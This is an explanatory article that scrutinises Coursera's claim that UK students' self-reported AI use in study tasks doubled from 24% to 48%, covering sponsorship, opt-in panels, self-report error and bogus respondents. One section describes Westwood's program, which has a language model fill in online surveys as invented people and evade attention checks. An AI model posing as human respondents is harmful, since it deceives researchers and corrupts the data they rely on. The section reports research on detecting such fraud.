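# Coursera's finding that UK students' use of AI doubled in a year

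## The survey, who paid for it and what it reported

University students in the United Kingdom estimate that they complete 48% of their study tasks with generative AI, up from 24% a year earlier. Both figures come from surveys that the online learning company Coursera commissioned, in October 2024 and October 2025. The second survey covered five countries, and UK students gave the highest estimate.

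Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code on request. Coursera also surveyed educators, defined as university professors, lecturers and seminar leaders. Students had become more enthusiastic about AI over the year, but educators had become less so, and fewer educators felt able to recognise work written by AI.

### Coursera and its products

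Andrew Ng and Daphne Koller, two computer science professors at Stanford University, launched Coursera in 2012. The company now has more than 195 million registered learners and offers courses, certificates and degrees from over 375 universities and businesses. It also sells a service to universities, Coursera for Campus, which had more than 770 customers according to Coursera's announcement of its 2025 results.

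Much of what Coursera sells these customers involves AI. Its *AI in Higher Education*, the full report on the 2025 survey, also describes these products. Coach is an AI tutor that explains course material and sets practice questions, and Course Builder helps staff put courses together. Coursera says its anti-cheating tools have cut plagiarised submissions by 90%. Its AI courses include one on ChatGPT for teachers, made by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, and one on generative AI for university leaders. Coursera also has an app inside ChatGPT that can show users its videos on a topic they are discussing.

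Five of the document's 33 pages are about these products, and another page, in the middle of the discussion of risks, covers the anti-cheating tools and links to the sales team. On the download page, Coursera lists learning about its platform among the reasons to read the survey. None of this is hidden, and much corporate research works this way, but Coursera earns money from universities that decide they need to do something about AI.

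### How Censuswide ran the two surveys

Coursera hired Censuswide, a market research firm headquartered in London, for both surveys. Censuswide's advertised services include "content generation" for marketing and public relations, meaning research that gives a client something to publish. In an older entry on the awards site of PRWeek, a trade magazine, the firm described its work as quick-turnaround research for the PR industry.

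For the 2024 survey, which covered only the UK, Censuswide questioned 1,000 students aged 18 to 24 and 501 educators anonymously online between 4 and 14 October. These details are from Coursera's press release, which the British education news site FE News published as *Students are using AI significantly less in their studies than educators think*. The 2025 survey ran online from 15 to 23 October and covered 4,261 students and educators in the UK, the United States, India, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. It included students over 24 as well, which matters when comparing the two years.

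Coursera does not say how Censuswide found these people. Censuswide refers to "an extensive network of respondents", which suggests an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer online surveys, usually for a reward. For a random sample, researchers select the participants rather than accept volunteers, and they can use statistical theory to estimate how far the result is likely to stray from the truth. That estimate is not reliable for an opt-in panel, because the people who join may differ from those who don't in ways nobody has measured. Gallup, the American polling company, adds that few panel members are active and that some are "professional respondents" who take many surveys in a short time for the incentives.

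Like Coursera's survey, a Bible Society report published in April 2025 described a change among young adults, in this case signs of a church revival. In its polling, done by YouGov, 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. The Pew Research Center, an American research institute, compared opt-in surveys of this kind with surveys that used random samples and found no clear evidence of a revival in the random ones. YouGov then re-examined its 2024 data and found fraudulent responses, and the Bible Society withdrew the report, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. Nobody has produced evidence of anything similar in Coursera's data, but the episode is a reason to look for a second source before trusting a large year-on-year change from a panel.

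### Release dates and main UK results

Coursera released the 2025 results in stages. It published the UK figures first, on 10 December 2025, in a press release that appeared as FE News' *Higher education divide widens* (2025), and the Saudi figures in January 2026. Library Learning Space (2026) dates the announcement of the full five-country report to 25 February. A second UK release, FE News' *New Coursera report*, accompanied the full report and describes it as "released today", without giving the date. The finding that made news in February was therefore based on what students said the previous October, and the December release had already reported that the UK figure had doubled.

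The table compares the main UK results. Its last column is in percentage points, which measure the difference between two percentages. A move from 24% to 48% is a rise of 24 points, although the figure has increased by 100%.

| UK result | 2024 | 2025 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of study tasks completed with AI, students' own estimate | 24% | 48% | +24 |
| The same share, as educators estimate it | 43% | 46% | +3 |
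| Students who say their grades have improved since using AI | 52% | 80% | +28 |
| Students who say their grades have improved substantially | 8% | 43% | +35 |
| Students who think AI has a positive impact on higher education | 67% | 85% | +18 |
| Educators who think so | 85% | 69% | −16 |
| Educators confident that they can detect AI-generated work | 42% | 26% | −16 |
| Educators who think that staff have the right skills to use AI | 37% | 27% | −10 |
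| Educators who say the higher education system is unprepared for AI | 62% | 46% | −16 |
| Students who say so | 52% | 47% | −5 |
| Educators who say their university has a policy on AI | 48% | 30% | −18 |

### What Coursera and Censuswide have not published

Coursera says its 2025 survey covered 4,261 people but does not break that total down by country, so the number of UK students behind the 48% is unknown. It has not published the questions or the full tables of answers. Nor has it said whether or how it weighted the results (adjusted them to correct for a sample with, say, too many women or too few first-year students).

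Coursera reported that 85% of UK students, 69% of UK educators and 77% of both groups combined took a positive view of AI. Since 77 is halfway between 69 and 85, the UK sample must have had roughly as many educators as students, assuming that Censuswide simply pooled the answers. Allowing for rounding, students made up between 44% and 56% of the sample. In 2024 there were two students for every educator. Coursera has not said whether all five countries had samples of the same size. If they did, the UK sample had about 850 people, about 425 of them students.

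The change in the mix of students and educators only slightly affects the figures that combine the two groups. In February, for instance, Coursera said that the share of UK students and educators who think the system is unprepared had fallen from 55% to 46%. If the two groups had been equal in size in 2024, the 55% would have been 57%.

Other discrepancies are harder to resolve from outside. In the full report, Coursera writes that 65% of UK students and educators believe AI can improve the quality of higher education, "a significant increase from 44% in 2024". The 2024 figure covered only students, and measured the share who thought AI had already improved quality. Among educators that year it was 72%, so the combined figure would have been about 53%. The average share of study tasks across the five countries also differs between sources. It is 44% in the press releases, including the international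 version that Intelligent CISO ran as *Only a quarter of global university educators confident they can spot AI*, but 41% in *Higher Education at the Inflection Point* (Baker-Stein, 2026), slides by Coursera's chief content officer, Marni Baker Stein, for a talk on 3 March 2026. The tables would show whether these discrepancies are slips or come from different ways of averaging.

Censuswide belongs to the British Polling Council, an association of polling firms that promotes openness about methods. The council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires any published account of a poll to give the sample size and the countries covered. Coursera's accounts do this, though they give the sample size only for the five countries combined. The polling firm must also put the exact questions, the tables and a description of the weighting on its website within two working days, or supply them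 on request. This also applies to a private client's survey once the client publishes the results. As of June 2026, Censuswide's website listed five polls under its British Polling Council heading, none of them for Coursera. Coursera's download page has the report but not the tables.

The words "on request" mean that this isn't a breach. It is also unclear whether the rules apply. According to the British Polling Council's *About The BPC*, the Council deals only with polls intended to measure the opinions of representative samples, and Coursera's notes on method don't call its samples representative. Censuswide's membership, which those notes mention, is not a seal of approval, though a reader could easily take it for one. The Council has no remit to police how polls are done, and its *Making A Complaint* forbids members to use membership "as any form of quality accreditation".

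### Three releases and their messages

When Coursera announced the 2024 results, the main finding was that students used AI less than educators thought. Educators guessed that students completed 43% of their work with it, while students reported 24%. In Times Higher Education's *Students ‘not using AI as much as academics think’* (2024), Baker Stein warned that universities "might overregulate based on this perception" and damage trust between staff and students. She wanted universities to teach students to use AI ethically instead.

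A year later, students' own figure had jumped to 48%, slightly above the 46% that educators now guessed. In its December release, Coursera focused instead on mood, reporting that students were gaining from AI while educators were losing confidence. Only 30% of UK educators said that their university had a policy on AI, down from 48%, which Coursera presented as falling "awareness and confidence in institutional governance".

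In February, Coursera presented the same 30% as good news. Under a heading about the progress of UK universities on "AI readiness and governance", it compared the figure with an average of 26% across the five countries and 20% in the United States, and left out the 48% from the year before. It also described the 30% as the share of universities that have a policy, when it was the share of educators who say their university has one. The UK was ahead of the other four countries and, going by what educators said, behind where it had been in 2024. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but each release gave only one of them.

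The February message did have other support. Fewer people called the system unprepared, and the proportion who thought unregulated AI could undermine the credibility of degrees had fallen from 70% to 55%. Both shifts had also appeared in the December release, and the February release repeated the drop in educators' confidence. The two releases differed mostly in emphasis, at least for the UK.

The rewording went further in the Saudi release. According to Mid-East.Info's *Coursera study* (2026), 77% of those surveyed thought universities must "further evolve" their frameworks before AI can be fully part of higher education. In the full report, the same 77% believe their institutions are unprepared to deal with AI.

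### How far commercial interest explains the results

Coursera's recommendation has changed much less than its message. Coursera called for university programmes in AI literacy when students seemed to use AI sparingly, and for staff training when use had doubled and educators felt unprepared. In *Ensuring a Positive Future for Education with AI*, Baker Stein used the 2024 results to argue that educators should enrol in online courses, and cited the record of Coursera's own AI tutor as evidence that such tools can help learning. Her slides of March 2026 present the survey's findings, followed by the same tutor and courses in AI literacy. It's reasonable to attribute both the remedy and the choice of headline figure in each release to the company's interests.

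Coursera sells AI training, so it can use a low figure for student use to argue that students need teaching, or a high one to argue that staff need to catch up. It has now done both. Its commercial motive therefore doesn't tell us whether 48% is too high or too low.

Coursera also published results that conflict with its commercial interests. It opens its report by telling universities how much employers value credentials in generative AI, but only 31% of UK students think that using AI in their studies will help prepare them for future work, down from 33% in 2024 and below the five-country average of 39%. The proportion of UK educators who think that AI has improved the quality of higher education fell from 72% to 58%.

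The decline in educators' confidence is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because lecturers who feel unskilled, or who can't tell whether a student wrote an essay, are likely customers for training and anti-cheating tools. A sponsor's interest could affect the choice and wording of the questions without readers noticing, and the only way to check is to read the questionnaire. The British Polling Council's rules offer some protection against selective publication, because they require the polling firm to release any unpublished findings that cast doubt on published ones.

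## What "48% of study tasks" measures

UK students in the 2025 survey estimated how much of their studying they complete using AI, and the 48% is the average of their answers. Nobody counted tasks or looked at the students' work. The 2025 releases don't use the word "average" for the UK students' answers, but Coursera's 2024 release on FE News does, and Coursera compares the two years directly.

Intelligent CIO LATAM accurately describes the matching five-country figure of 44% as self-reported by students. Turner's *Nearly Half of UK University Study Tasks Done with AI* presents the estimates as fact in its headline. Coursera's own wording also varies. In the December release on FE News, students use AI "to complete" 48% of their studies, while educators estimate how much of those studies "involve" it. Baker-Stein's slides describe students as completing tasks "with AI support". These phrases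 aren't equivalent, because an essay involves AI if its author asked ChatGPT a single question about the topic, but fewer students would say they used AI to complete it.

The average also counts every student equally, however many tasks they have. Suppose one student uses AI for 8 of 10 tasks (80%) and another uses it for 8 of 40 (20%). Their average share is 50%, but they used AI for only 16 of their 50 tasks, or 32%. So even if every student answered accurately, the proportion of all UK students' tasks that involve AI could differ from 48%. It would be higher if students who use AI for a larger share of their tasks tend to have more tasks than others, and lower if they tend to have fewer.

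### Adoption, frequency, delegation and AI-written work

Adoption is a different measure, the percentage of students who use AI at all. Coursera put it at 97% across the five countries. If every student used AI for one task in ten, adoption would be 100%, but the average share of study tasks involving AI would be 10%.

The 48% also doesn't measure how often students use AI. Coursera reports frequency separately, and in all five countries most respondents (students and educators together) said they used AI "always" or "often". Someone who looks up one word with ChatGPT every morning uses AI daily but may do nearly all their studying without it.

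AI could be doing most of the work on that 48% of tasks or very little of it, because Coursera has published no measure of how much AI contributes. Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026), in *Are they just delegating?*, asked students and teachers at German universities how often they used AI for several academic tasks, such as writing, coding and translating, on a scale from never to always. They also asked how much AI contributed to the outcome of each task, on a slider from "100% me" to "100% AI". More frequent use did not always mean a larger contribution from AI. Teachers used AI for translation more often than students did, but they did not hand over more of the work.

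The 48% is the share of study tasks that students count as completed with AI, which can be much larger than the proportion of coursework that AI writes. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject and write an essay on it. They allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI, and about 70% of that group did. An AI detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 22 percentage points more of the text in this group than among students who were not allowed AI. If everyone who used AI had counted the essay as completed with it, the group's share for this task would have been about 70%, roughly three times the 22-point difference in flagged text.

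Study tasks can include unassessed work and activities other than writing. For example, UK students' most common use of AI in the 2025 survey was time management. Coursera's closest figure on AI-written coursework is the 24% of students in the five countries who admitted submitting AI-generated work without disclosing it. That is a percentage of students, so it would include someone who submitted only one such essay in a whole degree.

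### Three students with an essay to write

Three hypothetical students each have an essay due on Friday. Aisha asks ChatGPT to explain a concept she didn't follow in the lecture, then writes the essay without it. Ben has ChatGPT draft the essay, changes a few sentences and submits it. Chloe asks ChatGPT to plan her week so that she has two free afternoons for the essay, then does all the reading and writing herself.

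All three can truthfully count the essay as a task they completed using AI. Aisha needed the explanation and Chloe followed the plan, but they could also truthfully leave the essay out because AI wrote none of their text. Their average share for this task is 100% if all three count it and 33% if only Ben does, even though their use of AI is the same in both cases.

The answer also depends on what a student thinks a task is. Most of the students in *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) used AI in two or three stages of the writing process, and few used it throughout. A student who used AI for two of five stages (reading, planning, drafting, editing and referencing) would answer 40% if they counted each stage as a task, but might answer 100% if they counted the whole essay as one. The same paper warns that researchers who rely on self-reports have limited control over what respondents take "use" to mean.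 Definitions and examples in a questionnaire can make the meaning clearer, but we can't tell whether Coursera's had any without seeing it.

### The only published distribution

Coursera has published the distribution of students' answers only for the five countries combined. The table adds a rough average, calculated as if every student in a band were at its midpoint.

| Share of tasks completed with AI | Students | Midpoint | Contribution to the average (points) |
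|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 13% | 12.5% | 1.6 |
| 26–50% | 50% | 38% | 19.0 |
| 51–75% | 26% | 63% | 16.4 |
| 76–100% | 11% | 88% | 9.7 |
| All students | 100% | | 46.7 |

The result is about 47%, slightly above the reported 44%. But the bands are wide, so the average could be anywhere from about 35%, if every student were at the bottom of their band, to about 59%, if every student were at the top. The reported 44% and the 41% on Baker-Stein's slides are both well inside that range, so we can't tell from the distribution which is right.

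Coursera says that 63% of students use AI for less than half their tasks. That figure combines the two lower bands, which include anyone who answered exactly 50%, so "half or less" would be safer. Coursera also says that only 5% use AI for more than 80% of their tasks. Since 11% are in the top band, about 6% must have answered between 76% and 80%. More students answered in that narrow range than above it, most likely because many said exactly 80%. Students who had counted their tasks would be unlikely to cluster at a round number.

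There is no breakdown of how AI use varies among UK students. An average of 48% could mean that nearly everyone uses AI for about half their work, or that half of students use it for 20% of their tasks and the other half for 76%. These two cases would create different problems for a university. The UK may not have the same spread as the five countries combined, because the countries differ. For example, Coursera found more variation in the United States than elsewhere, with 7% of students there not using AI at all, compared with 3% overall.

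### How well people estimate their own use

The best evidence on self-reports comes from older technology. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies…* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of studies, most of them about phones, that had both self-reports and automatic logs of people's use. The correlation between the two was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Someone who reports more use than a friend is therefore only somewhat more likely to be the heavier user.

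Errors in individual estimates can cancel out in an average, but in practice they usually didn't. Parry and colleagues compared groups' average estimates with their logged averages 49 times. Only three estimates were within 5% of the logged figure, while 23 were too high and 23 too low. Overall, people over-reported by 21%, but the margin of error ran from 6% too low to 54% too high, so the data don't establish a general tendency in either direction. If UK students overestimated by 21%, the true figure would be about 40%.

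*Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes a study by Junco in which 49 students estimated that they spent 145 minutes a day on Facebook, while software on their computers recorded 26 minutes. The software didn't record Facebook use on their phones, which may account for part of the gap.

Parry and colleagues point out that people find it hardest to recall things they do often, briefly and in the middle of something else. Many students use chatbots in roughly this way. Coursera's question is also harder to answer than one about minutes on Facebook, because students have to estimate how many tasks they did with AI and how many they did altogether, then work out the ratio.

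Evidence on AI itself is more recent and more limited. Contractor and Reyes had the logs from the ChatGPT accounts they provided, and about a week after the experiment they asked students what they had used AI for. In the group that could use AI, the logs showed that 56% had asked it to explain something, while 46% reported doing so. For drafting text the figures were 29% and 17%, and for editing 23% and 14%. These students had explicit permission to use AI and still under-reported it, especially for writing. Part of the difference may come from how a language model sorted the logs, since a student may not think of asking for one sentence as drafting.

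Some evidence does support students' self-reports. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at an elite American college, students' accounts of what they used AI for broadly matched the patterns in two sets of chat logs from elsewhere, and the paper takes this as a sign that the answers reflect real behaviour. The logs came from different people, however, so although they can support a claim that explaining concepts is a common use, they can't show whether a particular student who answered 50% should have answered 30%.

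### Rounding, forgetting and wanting to look good

A student who rounds to "about half" overstates a true share of 35% and understates one of 65%. These errors cancel only if as many students are below half as above it. In the five-country data more students are below, so rounding would raise the average. Students who don't know their share may also pick 50% as the safest answer, so a survey of them could produce an average near half.

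The distribution suggests this explains only part of the result. If students in the other three bands averaged their midpoints, those in the 26–50% band must have averaged about 33% to produce the reported 44%, which isn't possible if most of them answered exactly half. UK students, whose average is closer to 50%, may have answered differently.

Forgetting probably lowers the figure. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, an app on the phones of 495 adolescents recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. The adolescents estimated 1.63 hours straight after the recording period, but when they recalled the past year they estimated 1.44, about 12% less than the app had recorded. Their use may also have differed between the two periods. Students are likely to forget a quick question to a chatbot sooner than an essay it drafted. Coursera notes that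 AI is now part of search engines, browsers and office software, so students may not notice some of their use. But students who forget routine tasks they did without AI will overestimate the share they did with it.

Researchers have given the most attention to the wish to look good. The education news site The Hechinger Report describes an anonymous survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates by Ling, Kale and Imas. About 60% said they used AI, but respondents thought that 90% of students did. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* reports that undergraduates in a second survey attributed the gap largely to shame and worries about seeming incompetent. The researchers also offer another explanation, that students overestimate their peers' AI use because they see it open on so many screens. Students have long overestimated their classmates' drinking in much the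 same way.

Other methods avoid this ambiguity. In *Artificial Integrity*, Rismanchian and colleagues describe a preregistered study, whose plan they had fixed in advance, of how undergraduates worked through a course and what they wrote. More than half of the students who showed clear patterns of AI use denied it, according to a summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026).

*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, by Nguyen and Goto, used a list experiment in Vietnam. Researchers show one group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, and everyone says only how many apply to them. The difference between the groups' averages shows how common the sensitive behaviour is, without anyone having to admit to it. The rate of cheating with AI measured this way was almost three times the rate found by asking students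 directly.

Cheating is more embarrassing than asking for an explanation, so it would be wrong to multiply the 48% by anything like three. People may also overstate their use of AI. Imas agreed, in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, that the setting matters and that employees whose bosses want them to use AI might exaggerate. Some students may feel a similar pressure now that most of them approve of AI's effect on higher education. Overall, the research on students suggests under-reporting, so the 48% is more likely to be too low than too high as a measure of how often AI plays any part in these students' work. However, none of these researchers tested how accurately people estimate a share. Their research also doesn't show whether Censuswide's respondents were keener on AI than other students.

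### Why the educators' estimate is weak confirmation

UK educators in the 2025 survey put the share at 46%, but its closeness to the students' 48% doesn't by itself confirm the students' figure. The educators' estimate had risen only slightly, from 43% a year earlier, while the students' had doubled, so the gap closed almost entirely because students changed their answers. Coursera wrote in its December release that educators' perceptions had "aligned more closely with student norms", which implies that the educators' answers had changed more.

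Educators may have been roughly right in both years, in which case students under-reported their use in 2024. Or educators may have had little idea in either year and guessed a little under half both times. The two surveys can't show which is true. Educators see essays and presentations, but they rarely see a student revising or planning the week, and few were confident they could recognise AI-generated work.

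In 2024, Baker Stein suggested another explanation for the guesses, telling Times Higher Education that educators' own heavy use of AI might lead them to overestimate students' use. The UK figures fit this idea. The proportion of educators who used AI often or always was 69% in 2024 and 68% in 2025, about as stable as their guesses.

The German results fit it less well. Albers and colleagues asked more than 110 university teachers to predict students' answers, and promised an extra donation to a charity of the teacher's choice for a close guess. Teachers predicted far more AI use than they reported for themselves, and far more than students reported. Students, by contrast, did seem to judge others by themselves, since they assumed that teachers used AI about as much as they did. On the 100-point slider, the two groups' predictions about each other were off by about 26 points on average. Albers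 and colleagues could check the teachers' predictions only against students' self-reports, so if students understated their use, the predictions were more accurate than they appeared.

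## Whether AI use doubled, and whether the UK leads

The rise in UK students' estimate from 24% to 48% could mean that more of them had started using AI, or that existing users were giving it more of their work. Coursera published enough data in 2024 to roughly separate these two explanations.

### More users, and heavier use

In the 2024 survey, 21% of UK students said they didn't use AI in their studies, FE News reported. If the 24% average counts those students as zeros, the other 79% completed about 30% of their tasks with AI (24 ÷ 0.79). Coursera hasn't published the UK's share of non-users for 2025, but across the five countries it was 3%. If the UK was typical, the 48% average means that users completed about 49% of their tasks with AI.

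| UK students | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption (students who use AI) | 79% | 97% | 1.2 times |
| Intensity (share of tasks among users) | 30% | 49% | 1.6 times |
| Average over all students | 24% | 48% | 2 times |

Most of the doubling therefore came from heavier use. If adoption had grown as it did but users had still completed 30% of their tasks with AI, the average would have reached only 29%.

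Established users may have increased their use by more than the table suggests, because students who started using AI in 2025 probably use it less and bring down the average. If these newcomers used it for a quarter of their tasks, established users must have averaged about 55%. Censuswide surveyed different students each year, so this can't be checked.

Neither release says whether the averages include non-users, but this doesn't undermine the claim that use doubled. In 2024 Times Higher Education wrote that "a further 21 per cent" of students used no AI, which could mean that the 24% described users only. If only the 2024 figure leaves out non-users, the average over all students that year was about 19%, and use rose to about two and a half times its 2024 level. If only the 2025 figure leaves them out, use rose to 1.9 times its 2024 level.

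The exact number of UK students who don't use AI also makes little difference. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026), from the UK think tank HEPI, found that 95% of students used AI. At that rate, Coursera's 48% would be about 51% among users.

### Chance and age

Even if nobody's habits had changed, another sample of students would have given a slightly different average. The size of the difference depends on how many students are sampled and how much their answers vary. If Censuswide questioned equal numbers of students and educators in each country, about 425 UK students answered in 2025. In the five-country distribution, the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically fall from the average) is a little over 20 points. With 425 students, that gives a margin of error of about 2 points either way, or nearly 3 if UK answers varied more. For the 1,000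 students surveyed in 2024, the margin is about 1.5 points.

The margin of error for 425 students would be under 5 points even with the widest possible spread, where half did everything with AI and the other half did nothing with it. Chance can't explain a rise of 24 points. But these margins cover only random sampling error, not the ways an opt-in panel differs from other students.

Age is a more serious possibility, because only the 2025 survey included students over 24. Suppose younger students still averaged 24%. For the overall average to reach 48%, older students would have to make up 32% of the sample if they used AI for all their tasks, or half of it if they averaged 72%.

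If the five countries had equal samples, 32% of UK students cannot be using AI for more than 80% of their tasks. Coursera says that 5% of students across the five countries use it that much. Even if all of them were in the UK, they would be only about 25% of UK students.

Older students also show no sign of being unusually keen on AI. Among students and educators together, 83% of those aged 18 to 24 thought AI had a positive impact on higher education, against 59% of those aged 55 and over. Many in the older group must be educators, so this is weak evidence about older students. Age could still account for a few points. If a fifth of the UK sample were over 24 and averaged 60%, the younger students would have averaged 45%.

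### Other answers that changed

Censuswide may also have reached a different kind of student in 2025, or asked the question differently. Several other UK answers changed a lot between 2024 and 2025. The share of students who said their grades had improved substantially rose from 8% to 43%. The share of educators who said AI neither had nor could have a negative impact on higher education fell from 21% to 3%.

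Both could be real changes of opinion. The 18-point fall in the share of educators who said their university had a policy on AI is harder to explain that way, because universities would have had to scrap their policies or staff lose track of them. It is at least as likely that the mix of universities or job roles among the educators changed.

The answers about what students use AI for are also odd, because the three most common uses in 2024 became slightly less common on average while the share of tasks completed with AI doubled. According to FE News's figures for 2025, research fell from 56% to 42%, while exam revision rose from 43% to 44% and writing content such as essays rose from 39% to 45%. Students must therefore have been using AI more within each kind of work, or for other kinds. Time management, which wasn't in the top three in 2024, came first in 2025 with 48%. If students now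 count a weekly plan from ChatGPT as a completed study task, part of the rise is in unmarked work.

Or the second questionnaire may have offered a longer list of uses, so that fewer students chose each one. The question about the share of tasks may have changed too. Coursera's 2025 figures include the percentages of students who answered 0% to 25%, above 80% and, in Mid-East.Info's article on the Saudi results, 21% to 70%. Those cut-off points suggest that students gave a number or picked from narrow bands. If the 2024 questionnaire offered a few wide bands, the 24% would be a rougher estimate, and the two averages wouldn't be strictly comparable.

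Some answers barely changed, including the share of students who thought using AI would help prepare them for future work and the share of educators who used AI often or always. If the 2025 sample had contained more people who agree with anything favourable about AI, both figures should have risen. That makes a wholesale change in the panel less likely, but changes in the wording of particular questions could still have affected only some answers.

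### False answers in opt-in panels

Some people who take online surveys don't try to answer truthfully because they want to finish quickly and collect the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) studies them using a survey of 11,114 American adults that the Pew Research Center ran in November 2024. Pew included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no: whether respondents had visited the International Space Station, used Fizzypress (a social media platform Pew had made up), received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, or served on a rare class of icebreaker. Between 6% and 10% said yes to each, and 18% said yes to at least one.

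People who gave their age as 18 to 29 were especially likely to fail. Mercer warns against concluding that young people are careless, since people who answer only for the reward often claim to be young. They may do this because researchers want young respondents, so claiming to be young qualifies them for more surveys. The Pew Research Center had seen the same pattern in 2022, when 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Anyone who recruits students from an opt-in panel is therefore recruiting from the age group that these people often pretend to belong to.

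Careless respondents tend to answer yes. In the 2024 data, 10% of the youngest group said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. In an earlier Pew study with a similar test, only 1% to 2% of people in randomly recruited panels did so. Careless respondents also tend to choose the first option on the screen. When Pew reversed the order of the options, the share choosing a given answer changed by 7 points on average, and by 11 among those aged 18 to 29. After Pew removed everyone who had failed a trap question, these changes fell to 3 and 4 points. So if Censuswide changed the order or layout of the answers between 2024 and 2025, careless respondents alone could have changed some of the results.

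Pew deliberately left bogus respondents in its data. Survey firms usually try to remove them, but Coursera doesn't mention any checks in its notes on method. Some common checks don't work well anyway. Mercer says most bogus respondents get past filters for people who answer very fast or always tick the same box.

False survey answers distort figures for rare behaviour the most. In the Bible Society's report on churchgoing, since withdrawn, attendance among people aged 18 to 24 appeared to have quadrupled, from 4% to 16%, Emma Fowle recalls in Premier Christianity. The samples were large, with 19,101 adults in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024, according to CNN's Christopher Lamb. YouGov said in a statement quoted by Research Live that the fraudulent respondents were in "specific demographic groups particularly emphasised in this survey". The research institute NatCen, which runs the British Social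 Attitudes survey, found that monthly attendance among Christians under 35 was 26%, below the average of 36% in the three years before the pandemic.

If 4% of young adults really went to church, false respondents who all claimed to go would need to make up only 12.5% of the sample to raise the figure to 16%. An average share of study tasks is harder to inflate because genuine answers aren't close to zero. If genuine students still averaged 24% in 2025, false respondents who all answered 100% would have to make up nearly a third of the sample to raise the average to 48%. If false respondents picked numbers at random instead, they would average about 50% and would have to make up 92% of the sample.

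False answers also exaggerate the increase only if they became more common or changed in kind between the surveys. If the same share of respondents gave the same kind of false answers in both years, the increase among genuine students was larger than 24 points.

### Answers written by AI

False survey answers generated by AI could well have become more common. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, describes a program that takes online surveys by itself. It reads each page and sends the question to a language model, along with an invented person's age, education, income and all previous answers. It then fills in the answer with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

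Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College in the US, tested the program on attention checks, questions meant to catch people or bots who aren't reading properly. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Its answers were also consistent with each other. Invented people with higher incomes reported paying more rent, and those over 65 reported having children but spending no time at children's sports events. A survey firm checking for careless or contradictory answers wouldn't notice anything wrong.

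The draft is dated 16 October 2025, the day after Censuswide began its second survey, so the technology for this existed by then, but that doesn't show whether anyone was using it on survey panels. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer, a person who gives an AI agent a survey link, and an agent that joins a panel and takes surveys with nobody involved. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that to succeed on a well-run panel an agent would also need a convincing account history and have to pass identity and device checks.

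One of these critics works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. Prolific also paid for the main attempt to measure the problem, which Retraction Watch describes in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies appeared not to come from humans. At a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. In an earlier trial, Prolific's detection tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and cleared all 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the results, and that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

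The participants in Prolific's study had good records on earlier surveys. Coursera's respondents may not, so the low figure may not apply to them. Even so, people are probably a bigger problem than bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes social networks where people swap advice on getting into paid surveys they don't qualify for. Some live abroad and barely speak the language, so their answers look like a bot's. A person in another country could pose as a British student in the same way.

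Genuine students might also have used a chatbot to answer, but this is unlikely to have affected the 48% much, because a student has little reason to consult ChatGPT before choosing a percentage. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a small trial on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text, or tried to, but on a page that asked for a written answer.

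### How much of the rise could be false

Each of these explanations looks too weak to account for the whole increase, but their effects could add up. Suppose that 10% of the 2025 sample were false respondents who all answered 100%, and another 20% were students over 24 who averaged 70%. The remaining 70%, who were genuine younger students, would then have averaged 34%. Even with these deliberately pessimistic guesses, the younger students would have completed about 1.4 times as large a share of their tasks with AI as a year earlier.

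It is therefore safer to say that UK students' reported use of AI rose substantially than to say it doubled. The main reservation is that the survey question may have changed in 2025. It is possible to calculate limits on the effects of age and false answers, but not on the effect of a different question. Comparing the two questionnaires would quickly show whether it did change.

### The UK and the other four countries

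Coursera's February 2026 release, published on FE News, gives 48% for the UK, 38% for the United States and an average of 44% for the five countries. Coursera hasn't published figures for India, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, but if each country counts equally, those three must average about 45%.

India, Mexico and Saudi Arabia probably aren't all at 45%. Coursera says that Mexican students "report less intensive use of AI in their studies" than students elsewhere. If Mexico is at 38%, like the United States, India and Saudi Arabia must average 48%, the same as the UK. If Mexico is at 42%, they average 46%. With about 425 students in each country, the margin of error on the difference between two countries is roughly 3 to 4 points. The UK's lead over India or Saudi Arabia could therefore be due to chance, but its ten-point lead over the United States is well outside the margin.

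All this depends on the average being 44%. Baker-Stein's slides give 41%, and the difference is unexplained. With 41%, India, Mexico and Saudi Arabia would average only about 40%, and the UK would be clearly ahead of most of the others rather than sharing first place.

The share of students who avoid AI explains only part of the gap between the UK and the United States. American students who use AI complete about 41% of their tasks with it, compared with about 49% among UK users. In the United States, 7% of students avoid AI, and raising adoption from 93% to 97% would increase the US average by less than 2 points.

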